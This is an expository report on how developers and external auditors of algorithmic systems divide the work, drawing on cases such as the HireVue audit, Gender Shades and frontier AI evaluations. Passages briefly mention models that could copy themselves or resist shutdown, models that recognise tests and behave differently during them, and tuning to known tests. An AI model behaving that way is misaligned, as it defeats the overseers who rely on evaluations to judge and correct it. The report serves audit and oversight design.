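# Collaboration between developers and external auditors of algorithmic systems

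## What an algorithm audit is and who takes part

In an algorithm audit, auditors systematically and independently gather and judge evidence about an algorithmic system or its maker, then report to those concerned. Algorithmic systems range from simple statistical formulas that score loan applications to chatbots that answer questions on any subject. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing in nearly the same way, and says the subject of an audit can be a system, an organisation, a process or some combination of these.

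Writers disagree about what else an audit requires. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, argue that an audit of Twitter differs from ordinary research on Twitter because it compares the system's performance with the behaviour people expect of it, as part of holding someone to account. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the auditor must have formal access to the system and the audit must reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, on which others can act. Under that definition, a newspaper's investigation of an algorithm from the outside is not an audit. The looser definition includes such investigations, which matters because they have done much to make the public aware of algorithmic harm.

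### The people around a hiring tool

When a program scores job applicants, the software company that builds it is the developer. The employer that buys it and uses it to rank candidates is the deployer, though a large firm may build its own tool and be both. The applicants are the people affected. An external auditor is any person or body outside the developer that evaluates the tool. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, often call this role "evaluator" or "assessor".

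In New York City, audits also involve a regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144 of 2021. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring tool unless they ensure that someone has done a bias audit and give the required notices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the other terms, which are an audit before first use and every year after that, a public summary, and penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. The duty falls on the deployer, although a separate developer may hold the code and employ the people who understand it.

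Other laws assign the roles differently. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires federal institutions to assess their own systems with a questionnaire, which had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation when Cen and Alur wrote about it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year.

These parties want different things from an audit, according to *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators. A developer's engineers can use the findings to improve the system, and managers want to know whether it suits its purpose. Regulators check that it is lawful. Users may simply want to know why it made the decision it did about them.

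Regulators sometimes audit algorithms themselves. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that the site's rankings favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions. People affected by a system can also take part. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence. The auditors could not get the original database and worked with a civil society group to reach women who had suffered such violence.

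### First-, second- and third-party audits

The usual way to sort audits is by the auditor's tie to the developer.

In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system. Amazon made headlines in 2018 when it dropped a proposed hiring algorithm because an internal review had found discrimination against female applicants. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, cites the case as an exception, since companies do not normally publish the results of such reviews.

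In a second-party audit, a contractor does the work. The candidate-screening company pymetrics engaged the researchers Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which also screens candidates, by assessing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

A third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. For example, a newspaper could send the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. In the most cited real case, the newsroom ProPublica analysed risk scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting reoffending, and showed that they wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

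Of the 56 respondents to the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* who had taken part in an audit, 12 were first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party. The sample is small and may not represent the field.

When pymetrics marketed the Wilson and Mislove study as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. But pymetrics could have cited an older convention, which Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsider Oversight*. Under that convention, a second-party auditor is a customer or someone the customer hires, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body hired specifically for the audit, sometimes paid by the company being audited. Work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups does not conventionally count as auditing, although Raji, Xu and colleagues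 credit it with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems. They concede that the terms are unsettled.

The Eticas guide departs from that convention in the opposite direction, calling an audit "internal" when independent auditors carry it out with the developer and "third-party" when it is adversarial and proceeds without the developer's help. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor can be another team in the developer's own organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" for independent auditors who receive deep access to a company's confidential information, usually under a contract. Sources also differ on the audit that New York City law requires. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls it a third-party audit, while Cen and Alur class it as "external", meaning that the organisation hires the auditor.

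| Source | Outsider working for or with the developer | Outsider with no contract and no inside access |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | second-party | third-party |
| Hartmann and colleagues | second-party | third-party |
| Cen and Alur | external | third-party |
| Eticas Foundation | internal, or second-party | adversarial, or third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | third-party, if engaged specifically for the audit | not conventionally an audit, unless a regulator does it |
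| *Pragmatic auditing* | third-party, if independent | black-box |
| Brundage and colleagues | third-party | third-party assessment, but not a frontier AI audit |

The rest of this report uses the labels as defined in the first row of the table. In a first-party audit, the developer audits its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the developer does the work, and in a third-party audit, an outsider with no contract with the developer does it. An auditor hired by the employer doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the auditor has no contract with the developer but is paid by a client that wants to keep using the tool. Descriptions of such an audit should therefore name the client.

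Whether an auditor has a contract with the developer is separate from whether the developer cooperates. In a collaborative (or cooperative) audit, the developer gives an external auditor access and help. In an adversarial audit, the auditor has neither the developer's help nor privileged access, and usually sets out to expose harm. Second-party audits are collaborative almost by definition, but third-party audits can be either. Britain's data protection regulator has run what the DRCF paper calls "friendly audits" to test and improve its own auditing toolkit. *The Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, created 100 bots to watch videos on TikTok and see what the recommendation algorithm learned about them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) uses "collaborative audit" differently, to mean one in which volunteers test a platform without the company's help.

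### What the auditor examines, and against what

A bias audit under the New York law checks a tool against a fixed requirement. Mökander and colleagues call this a compliance audit. A risk audit, by contrast, is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what could go wrong.

A compliance audit is limited by its standard. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An open search may catch what the standard leaves out. When Eticas looked at facial recognition in the insurance sector, it learned that earlier research had shown bias against women and people of colour, but that nobody had tested the technology on people with visible disabilities.

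According to the DRCF paper, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but cannot provide assurance. Anyone who wants a certificate to show customers therefore needs a standard first, though looking for an unknown fault requires a more open-ended audit. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance checks alone are not enough for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Standards for these models had yet to emerge in 2023, and one model can serve so many purposes that rules written for a single sector don't cover most of its uses.

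An auditor can also examine the system, the organisation around it, or both. The DRCF paper divides the work into governance, empirical and technical audits. In a governance audit of the hiring tool, the auditor would check whether the employer has sound policies and whether a person with real authority reviews the rankings. In an empirical audit, the auditor would feed test applications into the tool and compare the results across groups. This can show that something is wrong but generally not why, so in a technical audit the auditor would then examine the training data, the code and the measure of success that the developers optimised.

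Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine organisations. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. A company may guard a model poorly against theft even if the model passes every test, and a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

Their definitions are useful because frontier AI companies and their evaluators use the same words loosely. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power used in training. *Evaluation* measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An *assessment* involves either or both. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that standards are met. Under these definitions,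 a set of test scores for a model is an evaluation that an audit might draw on.

### From housing tests to general-purpose models

Auditing began as a way to detect discrimination by people. Sandvig and colleagues trace it to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests for racial discrimination in housing; a course timeline by Penn HCI starts earlier, in 1960s Britain. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared how employers treated them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney studied the ads Google displayed for people's names and found that they were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black than when it sounded white.

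The following year Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms as a research programme. They outlined five designs: reading the code, surveying users, collecting a platform's responses to automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers, which they thought the most promising. Housing studies had sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much, but an algorithm audit usually singles out one company. They wrote that this gives it an "inherently oppositional character".

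Companies such as pymetrics and HireVue later commissioned audits of their own systems, and then laws began to require audits. The subject widened again with general-purpose language models. Mökander and colleagues proposed that independent outsiders audit the company, its model before release, and the products built on that model. Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, now test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems, which developers then fixed.

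### Who holds the knowledge

In every form of audit, the auditor starts out knowing less about the system than its developer does. The DRCF paper describes a chain of unequal knowledge in which the developer usually knows more about how a system works than the organisation that deploys it, and the deployer knows more than the regulator or the people affected. An audit is supposed to narrow these gaps, but even publishing the code may not be enough. Sandvig and colleagues cite the discussion site Reddit, which made most of its ranking algorithm public, yet expert programmers disagreed sharply about what one part of it did. An algorithm's behaviour also depends on the data it runs on, which the developer usually holds.

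The developer also cares how the audit turns out. Sandvig and colleagues describe an early case in which American Airlines ran a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The system listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive, and the company's president told Congress that American had built it to gain this advantage. Few developers are this open, and most have less to hide, but any developer could lose sales or face a lawsuit over a bad report.

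The people best able to find faults in a system often face limits on disclosing them. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock said that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements that keep them from publicising the problems they find. Third-party auditors share their results publicly but have the least access to the systems they investigate.

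## Whether to work with the developer or independently of it

A developer that cooperates with an audit can offer access, staff time and knowledge that nobody else has. It can also use the relationship to influence what the auditor examines and what the public hears. Whoever arranges an audit has to weigh the help against the influence. Advocates of both cooperation and independence make more confident claims than the evidence supports.

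### The case for cooperation

Mökander and colleagues claim that audits of large language models need "active collaboration between technology providers and independent auditors" to be feasible and effective. Some of the premises behind this claim are better supported than others.

One argument for working with developers is that it gives auditors access. Developers offer some models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs and receive outputs, and they do not publish other models at all. An outsider cannot examine an unreleased model or the company's internal procedures unless the company provides access. The need for access is hard to dispute, but a law could force a developer to admit auditors even if it did not want to cooperate.

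They also argue that evaluating a language model takes resources and technical skill that its developer is best placed to provide. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published by the frontier AI company Anthropic, gives an example. Anthropic had trained its Claude models to expect conversations in a fixed text format, and Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers without it. Researchers at Stanford ran Claude through HELM, a public collection of tests, and left the format out so that they could prompt every company's model in the same way. Anthropic considered the results misleading. The Stanford team had a good reason, since a comparison between companies is of little use if each one chooses its own test conditions. But an auditor who wants to know what a particular model can do would need the developer's advice on how to run it.

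The most important premise is that audits are most effective when developers and independent auditors work together to identify and manage risks. Mökander and colleagues say previous research has shown this, but they cite only Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about auditing in general, and give no page number. The book is too old to have compared cooperative with adversarial audits of language models. Mökander and colleagues also cite it for the idea that an auditor's independence makes an evaluation more objective, which is closer to the argument for working independently of the developer. The citation may support a general view of auditing, but it does not support a finding about AI.

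Their own proposal rests on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, developers and policymakers. This is a reasonable basis for designing a procedure, but it does not test whether cooperative audits find more faults. They still prefer auditors from outside the company, because internal auditors may collude with it and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business.

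### An evaluation that might have found more

An early outside evaluation of Anthropic's models provides more direct evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested the models for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources, copying themselves or becoming hard to shut down. Anthropic had expected the work to be straightforward, but ARC needed a lot of scientific and engineering support, and the staff who provided it full-time had less time for the company's own evaluations.

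Auditors usually limit what they tell a developer about their tests, to protect the integrity of the results. When Anthropic's staff read ARC's final report, they concluded that they could have helped ARC identify more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its method. Getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities is difficult research that takes skilful prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and most people with these skills work for AI companies.

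The remark deserves some weight because Anthropic was admitting, against its own interest, that its models might be capable of worse than the audit had shown. When testing for dangerous capabilities, an unskilled tester makes the model look safer than it is, so expert help guards against false reassurance. But the remark is one developer's opinion about one audit, and Anthropic did not name anything that ARC had missed or report a second test with fuller cooperation.

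Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reprint the remark and agree that a developer's engineers can be useful. The engineers might help with fine-tuning, suggest realistic test cases, or connect the model to the tools it would have in real use. But letting developers influence an audit however they like would undermine its independence. Casper and colleagues prefer that auditors make specific requests for help and that developers answer them in good faith.

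An auditor might want to keep a method secret because a developer that knows the tests can change how the model responds to those particular cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. If ARC had shared everything in advance, Anthropic could have improved the tests, but readers of the report would have had to trust that Anthropic used the information only for that purpose.

### The case for distance

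Casper and colleagues point out that a well-resourced developer can shape an audit before any testing begins by choosing which auditors receive privileged access. They also note that early outside audits of OpenAI's GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous capabilities and did not appear to cover misinformation, discrimination or the representation of different groups. They do not accuse OpenAI of excluding those subjects, but an auditor who depends on the company's permission can pursue only the questions the company allows.

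Some companies never give permission for an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit consultancy ORCAA, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that lawyers fear an audit might reveal a problem the company can't fix, because the company could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. She said this was the most common reason ORCAA didn't get a job. Wilson et al. (2021), who audited pymetrics, offer the cooperative audit as a method for "willing private companies". Such audits therefore miss the unwilling companies, which may well have more to hide.

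Developers can also influence the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the companies demanded to review the results before publication. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays them.

Even an honest report can mislead people. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns of "audit-washing", in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance and the company claims credit without doing the work. In this report, the term also covers a sound but narrow audit that a company misreports. The paper's examples include a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times during the period it covered.

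### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's audit of HireVue in April and May 2020 shows what cooperation can uncover and how a company can misuse the result. The audit covered HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including students. The software analysed video answers and games, then scored each candidate in eight areas such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

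ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) presents the HireVue audit as "an extended conversation". ORCAA asked people how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to several teams inside HireVue, and to a client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups representing neuro-atypical and minority candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then discussed which concerns were most pressing and drew up lists of steps for the company to take.

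One problem was found in data that only HireVue held, and an outsider sending in test applications would have had little chance of noticing it. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech to score automatically. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates across ethnic groups. A main cause was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA did not report whether the affected candidates received fairer scores.

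The audit had considerable limits, which ORCAA stated. It covered one use of the software, which ORCAA described as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures of job performance. ORCAA had not independently checked whether HireVue had made the repairs it had promised.

HireVue announced the results on January 12, 2021, in a press release that called the same assessment "a representative use case" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments", meaning the pre-built ones it had examined, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The press release quoted this finding but replaced "the" with HireVue's name in brackets, so the sentence could seem to cover all the company's assessments. *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's website by its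 chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), made the same substitution without brackets.

HireVue rejected the charge of misrepresentation. It told The Markup that it had made the full report available and that the press release specified which scenario the audit covered. Both statements are true, although VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* notes that people had to sign a legal agreement to read the report. Zuloaga added that HireVue had been open to a broader audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Zuloaga said the two companies worked together to choose one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

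ORCAA's account is partly consistent with this. ORCAA said it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because complex examples teach more. The two accounts conflict on whether the case was representative, but neither suggests that HireVue imposed a narrow audit on a reluctant auditor. HireVue also said it did not restrict access. The report contained no analysis of code or training data, which Zuloaga attributed to ORCAA's focus on how the tool affects people. O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. HireVue could therefore interpret the audit in public without being corrected by the person best placed to do so.

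Critics objected more to the publicity than to the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but said that turning it into marketing material undermined the whole field. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of ethics washing, which its chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told the same outlet that any problems with the release had to do with the absence of legal standards for audits. That is a fair point, but ORCAA had ended its report by calling the voluntary audit evidence that HireVue cares about fairness, and an auditor can expect a client to use such praise.

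On the same day, HireVue announced that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. ORCAA recorded that this phase-out began before the audit, although headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggest a link between the two. HireVue attributed the change to internal research showing that facial data added little to its predictions, and Parker also mentioned negative news coverage. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021), the announcement came a year after the group, acting independently of HireVue, filed an FTC complaint against the company. The effects of the research, the coverage and the complaint can't be separated, but the product's most visible change did not originate in the cooperative audit.

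### Repairs after an uninvited audit

The best evidence that an uninvited audit can lead to repairs comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify faces as male or female: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. They assembled photographs with a much more even mix of genders and skin types than the usual test sets. They then sent the images to each service and recorded the answers, as any software developer could. All three services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

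In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined what the companies did next. They repeated the test on the three services in August 2018 and added two that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces each service misclassified and the gap between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between groups, May 2017 | Gap between groups, August 2018 |
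|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | no | no data | 8.7% | no data | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no | no data | 6.6% | no data | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's service, however, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

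This is good evidence that the named companies' products improved, but weaker evidence that naming them was the cause. The companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. Amazon and Kairos also had no 2017 results, so their products might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The first audit also had some effect on Kairos, which responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. However, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which supports a causal link. The audit probably at least affected their priorities, though how much is unknown.

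The size of the improvement is uncertain too, because the follow-up used the same photographs, and a company could have tuned its product to similar images without making it better in general. The follow-up also tested only gender classification. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, it found false matches 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

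The repeat test, an outside measurement, revealed a much higher error rate than readers would have known from IBM's announcement alone. IBM put its new error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.46%, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

*Gender Shades* involved some contact between the auditors and the companies. In December 2017 the auditors sent their results to the three companies, with the company names removed, and waited until February 2018 to publish the names. The companies could act on the results in the meantime, but they had no say over the audit's questions or the publication date. IBM used the time to prepare an update, and Buolamwini presented IBM's new results together with the original findings. The auditors borrowed this procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw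 commonly give the maker a fixed period to respond before they go public.

### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of cooperation can reply that facial analysis was an unusually easy target. Anyone could buy access to the services, and the fault was visible in the outputs. The public could also understand it. Raji told The Markup that people readily grasp bias in facial recognition because they can see the photographs and the error rates, but find bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates harder to relate to. Without a fine or legal penalty, an uninvited auditor depends on public outrage, which is an unreliable way to get software fixed.

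Testing from the outside also tends to reveal faults but not their causes. According to Casper and colleagues, the main repair it allows is training the system on the examples it got wrong, which may not fix the underlying problem. Outside testing can also miss faults altogether, since a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

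Supporters of distance can answer that cooperation guarantees neither depth nor repair. HireVue says it put no limits on access, and its audit still didn't examine the code. Facebook's civil rights audit is an even more awkward case for the view that working together gets things fixed. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the auditors' final report, in July 2020, was anything but soft. It described some of Facebook's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would put more of the proposals into practice but would not make every change. The German Marshall Fund paper credits the auditors with real independence and concludes that reputational damage was not enough to force reform. (The audit concerned Facebook's policies more than its algorithms, but the problem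 is the same.)

Much of this dispute depends on what cooperation includes. It can mean that the developer gives the auditor access and answers technical questions, or that the auditor lets the developer shape the scope, wording or timing of the report. The arguments of Mökander and colleagues and of Anthropic support the first kind, while the worst cases of audit-washing come from the second, or from what a company does once it has the report. An auditor can in principle accept help without giving the developer influence over the report, but it is hard to be firm with people whose goodwill the work depends on every day. Casper and colleagues warn that auditors may feel pressure not to insist on the access they need.

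The evidence is therefore stronger for working independently. Raji and Buolamwini compared error rates before and after an uninvited audit, and made an imperfect comparison between companies. The argument that cooperation works better rests on a general book about auditing, a developer's recollection and the sensible observation that insiders know more. Cooperation may still work better for language models, where the insiders' advantage is greatest. But developers should not cite "research" to persuade auditors that working independently is less effective.

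### Choosing an approach

The question an audit has to answer is usually a better guide than a general preference for collaboration or independence. The recommendations below follow from the cases above, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | Suggested approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product already in use treat groups differently? | Independent | Outputs can show it, and the developer cannot prepare for a test it does not know about |
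| Why does the product do this, and what would fix it? | Cooperative | The answer may lie in code, training data or internal records, as with HireVue's short answers |
| Could an unreleased model do something dangerous? | Cooperative, with the auditor in charge of the tests | Outsiders cannot reach the model, and unskilled testing makes it look too safe |
| Does the company follow sound procedures? | Cooperative | The auditor needs documents and interviews with staff |
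| Are the company's public claims about its product accurate? | Independent where outputs are enough | IBM's figure and the outside measurement differed almost fivefold |
| Has the developer repaired a known fault? | Independent repeat test, or the auditor's own check on the inside | ORCAA had to take HireVue's word |
| Should anyone use such a system at all? | Independent, with the people it affects | A developer usually opens its doors to improve a product, not to have it withdrawn |

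Practical limits may rule out the approach the table recommends. If the developer refuses to take part, an auditor can still test what is publicly available and state which questions remain open. If the product is not publicly available and no law compels access, an independent audit may be impossible. A cooperative audit of one narrow use is then better than nothing, provided the auditor can publicly correct a client who exaggerates the result.

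When there is enough time and money, it makes sense to use both approaches, and the order matters. For a product already on the market, starting from the outside works well. The auditor first measures the problem without the developer's knowledge, so the developer cannot influence the result. The auditor then sends the developer the findings with a fixed publication date, as in *Gender Shades*. If the developer wants to cooperate, the auditor can look for the cause from the inside. After the repair, someone repeats the original test, preferably with new examples as well as the old ones, in case the developer has merely tuned the product to the first set.

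An audit of an unreleased model has to begin with the developer's cooperation. The developer gives the auditor access to the model, explains how to run it properly and supplies the relevant documents. Once the model is on sale, other people who are independent of the developer can test it as ordinary customers. They may find faults that appear only in real use, and they can check whether the product still behaves as the first audit reported.

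An auditor can reduce the conflict that Anthropic described between secrecy and expert help by testing in two rounds. The auditor first runs the tests without revealing them to the developer and records the results. The auditor then shows the method to the developer's engineers, asks how to get more out of the model, and runs an improved version. The auditor reports both sets of results and the advice the developer provided. If the second round uncovers dangerous behaviour that the first one missed, the developer's help was useful. If the model looks safer in the second round, the auditor should find out whether the developer changed it between rounds, and should hold back some tests that the engineers have never seen.

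## Who does which part of the evaluation

A developer and an auditor who agree to work together have eight tasks to divide: saying what the system should do, documenting how it works, choosing the questions, building the tests, running them, interpreting the results, deciding whether to release the system, and repairing it. An uninvited auditor faces many of the same tasks without the developer's help.

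*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) separates internal auditors, who have a contract with the organisation they examine, from external auditors, who have none. Internal auditors therefore include both a company's own staff (first-party) and the firms it hires (second-party). They typically check compliance and try to limit the company's liability. External auditors choose their own targets, usually to reduce harm to the people they represent, and they struggle to get information. Companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods once the results are published.

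An audit can take place before a system goes into use, during a cycle of redesign and limited release, or after wide adoption. An internal auditor can take part from the start and may spot a fault before it hurts anyone, but then has to persuade colleagues or a paying client to act. External auditors can take their findings to the public, though often only after the harm has begun. Neither group can be sure that an audit will lead to change. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies, looked at audits by journalists, regulators and others, and concluded that only some audits achieve the accountability they aim for.

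For each task, then, it helps to ask whether the work depends more on early access or on freedom from the developer.

### Purpose, documents and questions

The developer knows what it built the system to do, and the deployer knows how people actually use it. Both should write this down before testing starts, precisely enough that it can be checked. If the developer defines success alone, it may choose a standard its system already meets, while an auditor working alone may judge the system on a use that nobody intended. Such a use is sometimes the right thing to test, though, because people do use products in unintended ways.

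The developer has to provide the documentation, because only the developer has the records of where the training data came from and what changed between versions, and an outsider can reconstruct very little of this. But if the developer works alone, nobody can tell whether the documents describe the right system. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the model they are using is the one an auditor tested, or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers can give each component a hash value, a short code that changes if the file changes. An auditor who records the hash value can later show which version the report covers.

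Outsiders should have the final say on which questions the evaluation covers, since a developer may avoid those it would rather not answer. People affected by the system are a good source of questions, because they may notice harm before any auditor does. They sometimes also take a leading part in the work. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents about auditing AI systems as assembled wholes, and found end-users in that role in 23 of them. Outsiders who choose questions without the developer can miss problems visible only from inside, such as the short answers that HireVue's software failed to score. The developer should therefore give the auditor its list of known faults, complaints and worries, and the auditor should decide what to do with it.

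### Tests and results

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. The claim is only as sound as those tests. The developer can usually build them faster than an external auditor can, because it knows the model and has the equipment, but it may build them around the dangers it has already dealt with.

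As a compromise, the developer can build the tests and an outsider can review them. Transluce, an AI research organisation, agreed to review OpenAI's internal tests of behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reviewing tests takes less work than building new ones, and it can show that a test measures the wrong thing. It is less likely to reveal that the tests omit a whole subject, so the reviewer should also write some new tests.

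When a test is run matters more than who runs it. A developer's engineers can run it themselves if the auditor can check the settings and the full output. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, external auditors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it could already have done serious damage there. Testing the finished model also doesn't check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. In addition, some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

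The developer therefore mainly has to do the testing throughout development, and an outsider needs either to be present or to see the evidence afterwards. Apollo Research suggests that outsiders examine the training process, including saved intermediate versions of the model, the signals used to reward its behaviour, and the developer's responses to warning signs.

Interpreting the results is the part of an evaluation that benefits most from developers and auditors working together. Davis and colleagues cite work on radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. The data scientist might see a pattern in the inputs, while the radiologist could tell which errors would endanger a patient.

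When developers interpret their own results, they may leave out the reasoning. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe, especially for biological and cyber threats. Outsiders make mistakes too, as when Stanford's researchers left out the text format that Claude expected. It is safer for each side to write its own interpretation and let readers see where they differ. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier AI companies to allow this.

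### Release and repair

The developer decides whether to release a system, unless the law gives a regulator that power. A deployer decides whether to use the system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which outsiders share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about risk and the company remains publicly accountable for its decisions. An auditor who could approve a release would have a reason to defend that approval in later audits.

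If the developer decides whether to launch without hearing from the auditor directly, the managers who most want to launch may be the ones who summarise the bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore asks for prompt, unfiltered contact between evaluators and company boards. Someone inside the company also needs clear authority to stop a launch. Auditors seem to check this rarely. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, and only four assessed whether anyone had clear decision-making authority over the system.

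The developer should make repairs because it controls the code and the training. The auditor can explain the fault and suggest a remedy, but an auditor who designs the repair will later have to evaluate their own work. A developer that declares a fault fixed after repairing it is also judging its own work. The deployer can limit or suspend use of the system until the fault is fixed.

### Auditing the organisation, the model and the application

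With large language models, these tasks come up more than once, because one company trains the model and others build products on it. Mökander and colleagues propose an audit at each of three layers. A governance audit examines the organisation that designs and distributes the model. A model audit examines the model before release but after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns general language patterns from a large body of text. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

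The layers exist because no single auditor has enough information. An auditor of the model cannot know whether customers will use it to write recipes or to summarise medical notes, which carry very different risks. An auditor of a medical product built on the model sees how it is used but may know nothing about how the model was made. Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors at each layer to be required to take into account the results of audits at the other layers.

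Suppose a model audit shows that a language model often misreads medical abbreviations. An auditor examining a hospital's note-summarising product would then test abbreviations first, using real notes from that hospital. If these tests reveal a worse problem than the model audit did, the governance auditor can ask the model's developer how it collects customer complaints and whether those complaints reach the people who train the model. The next model audit can include the abbreviations the product misread.

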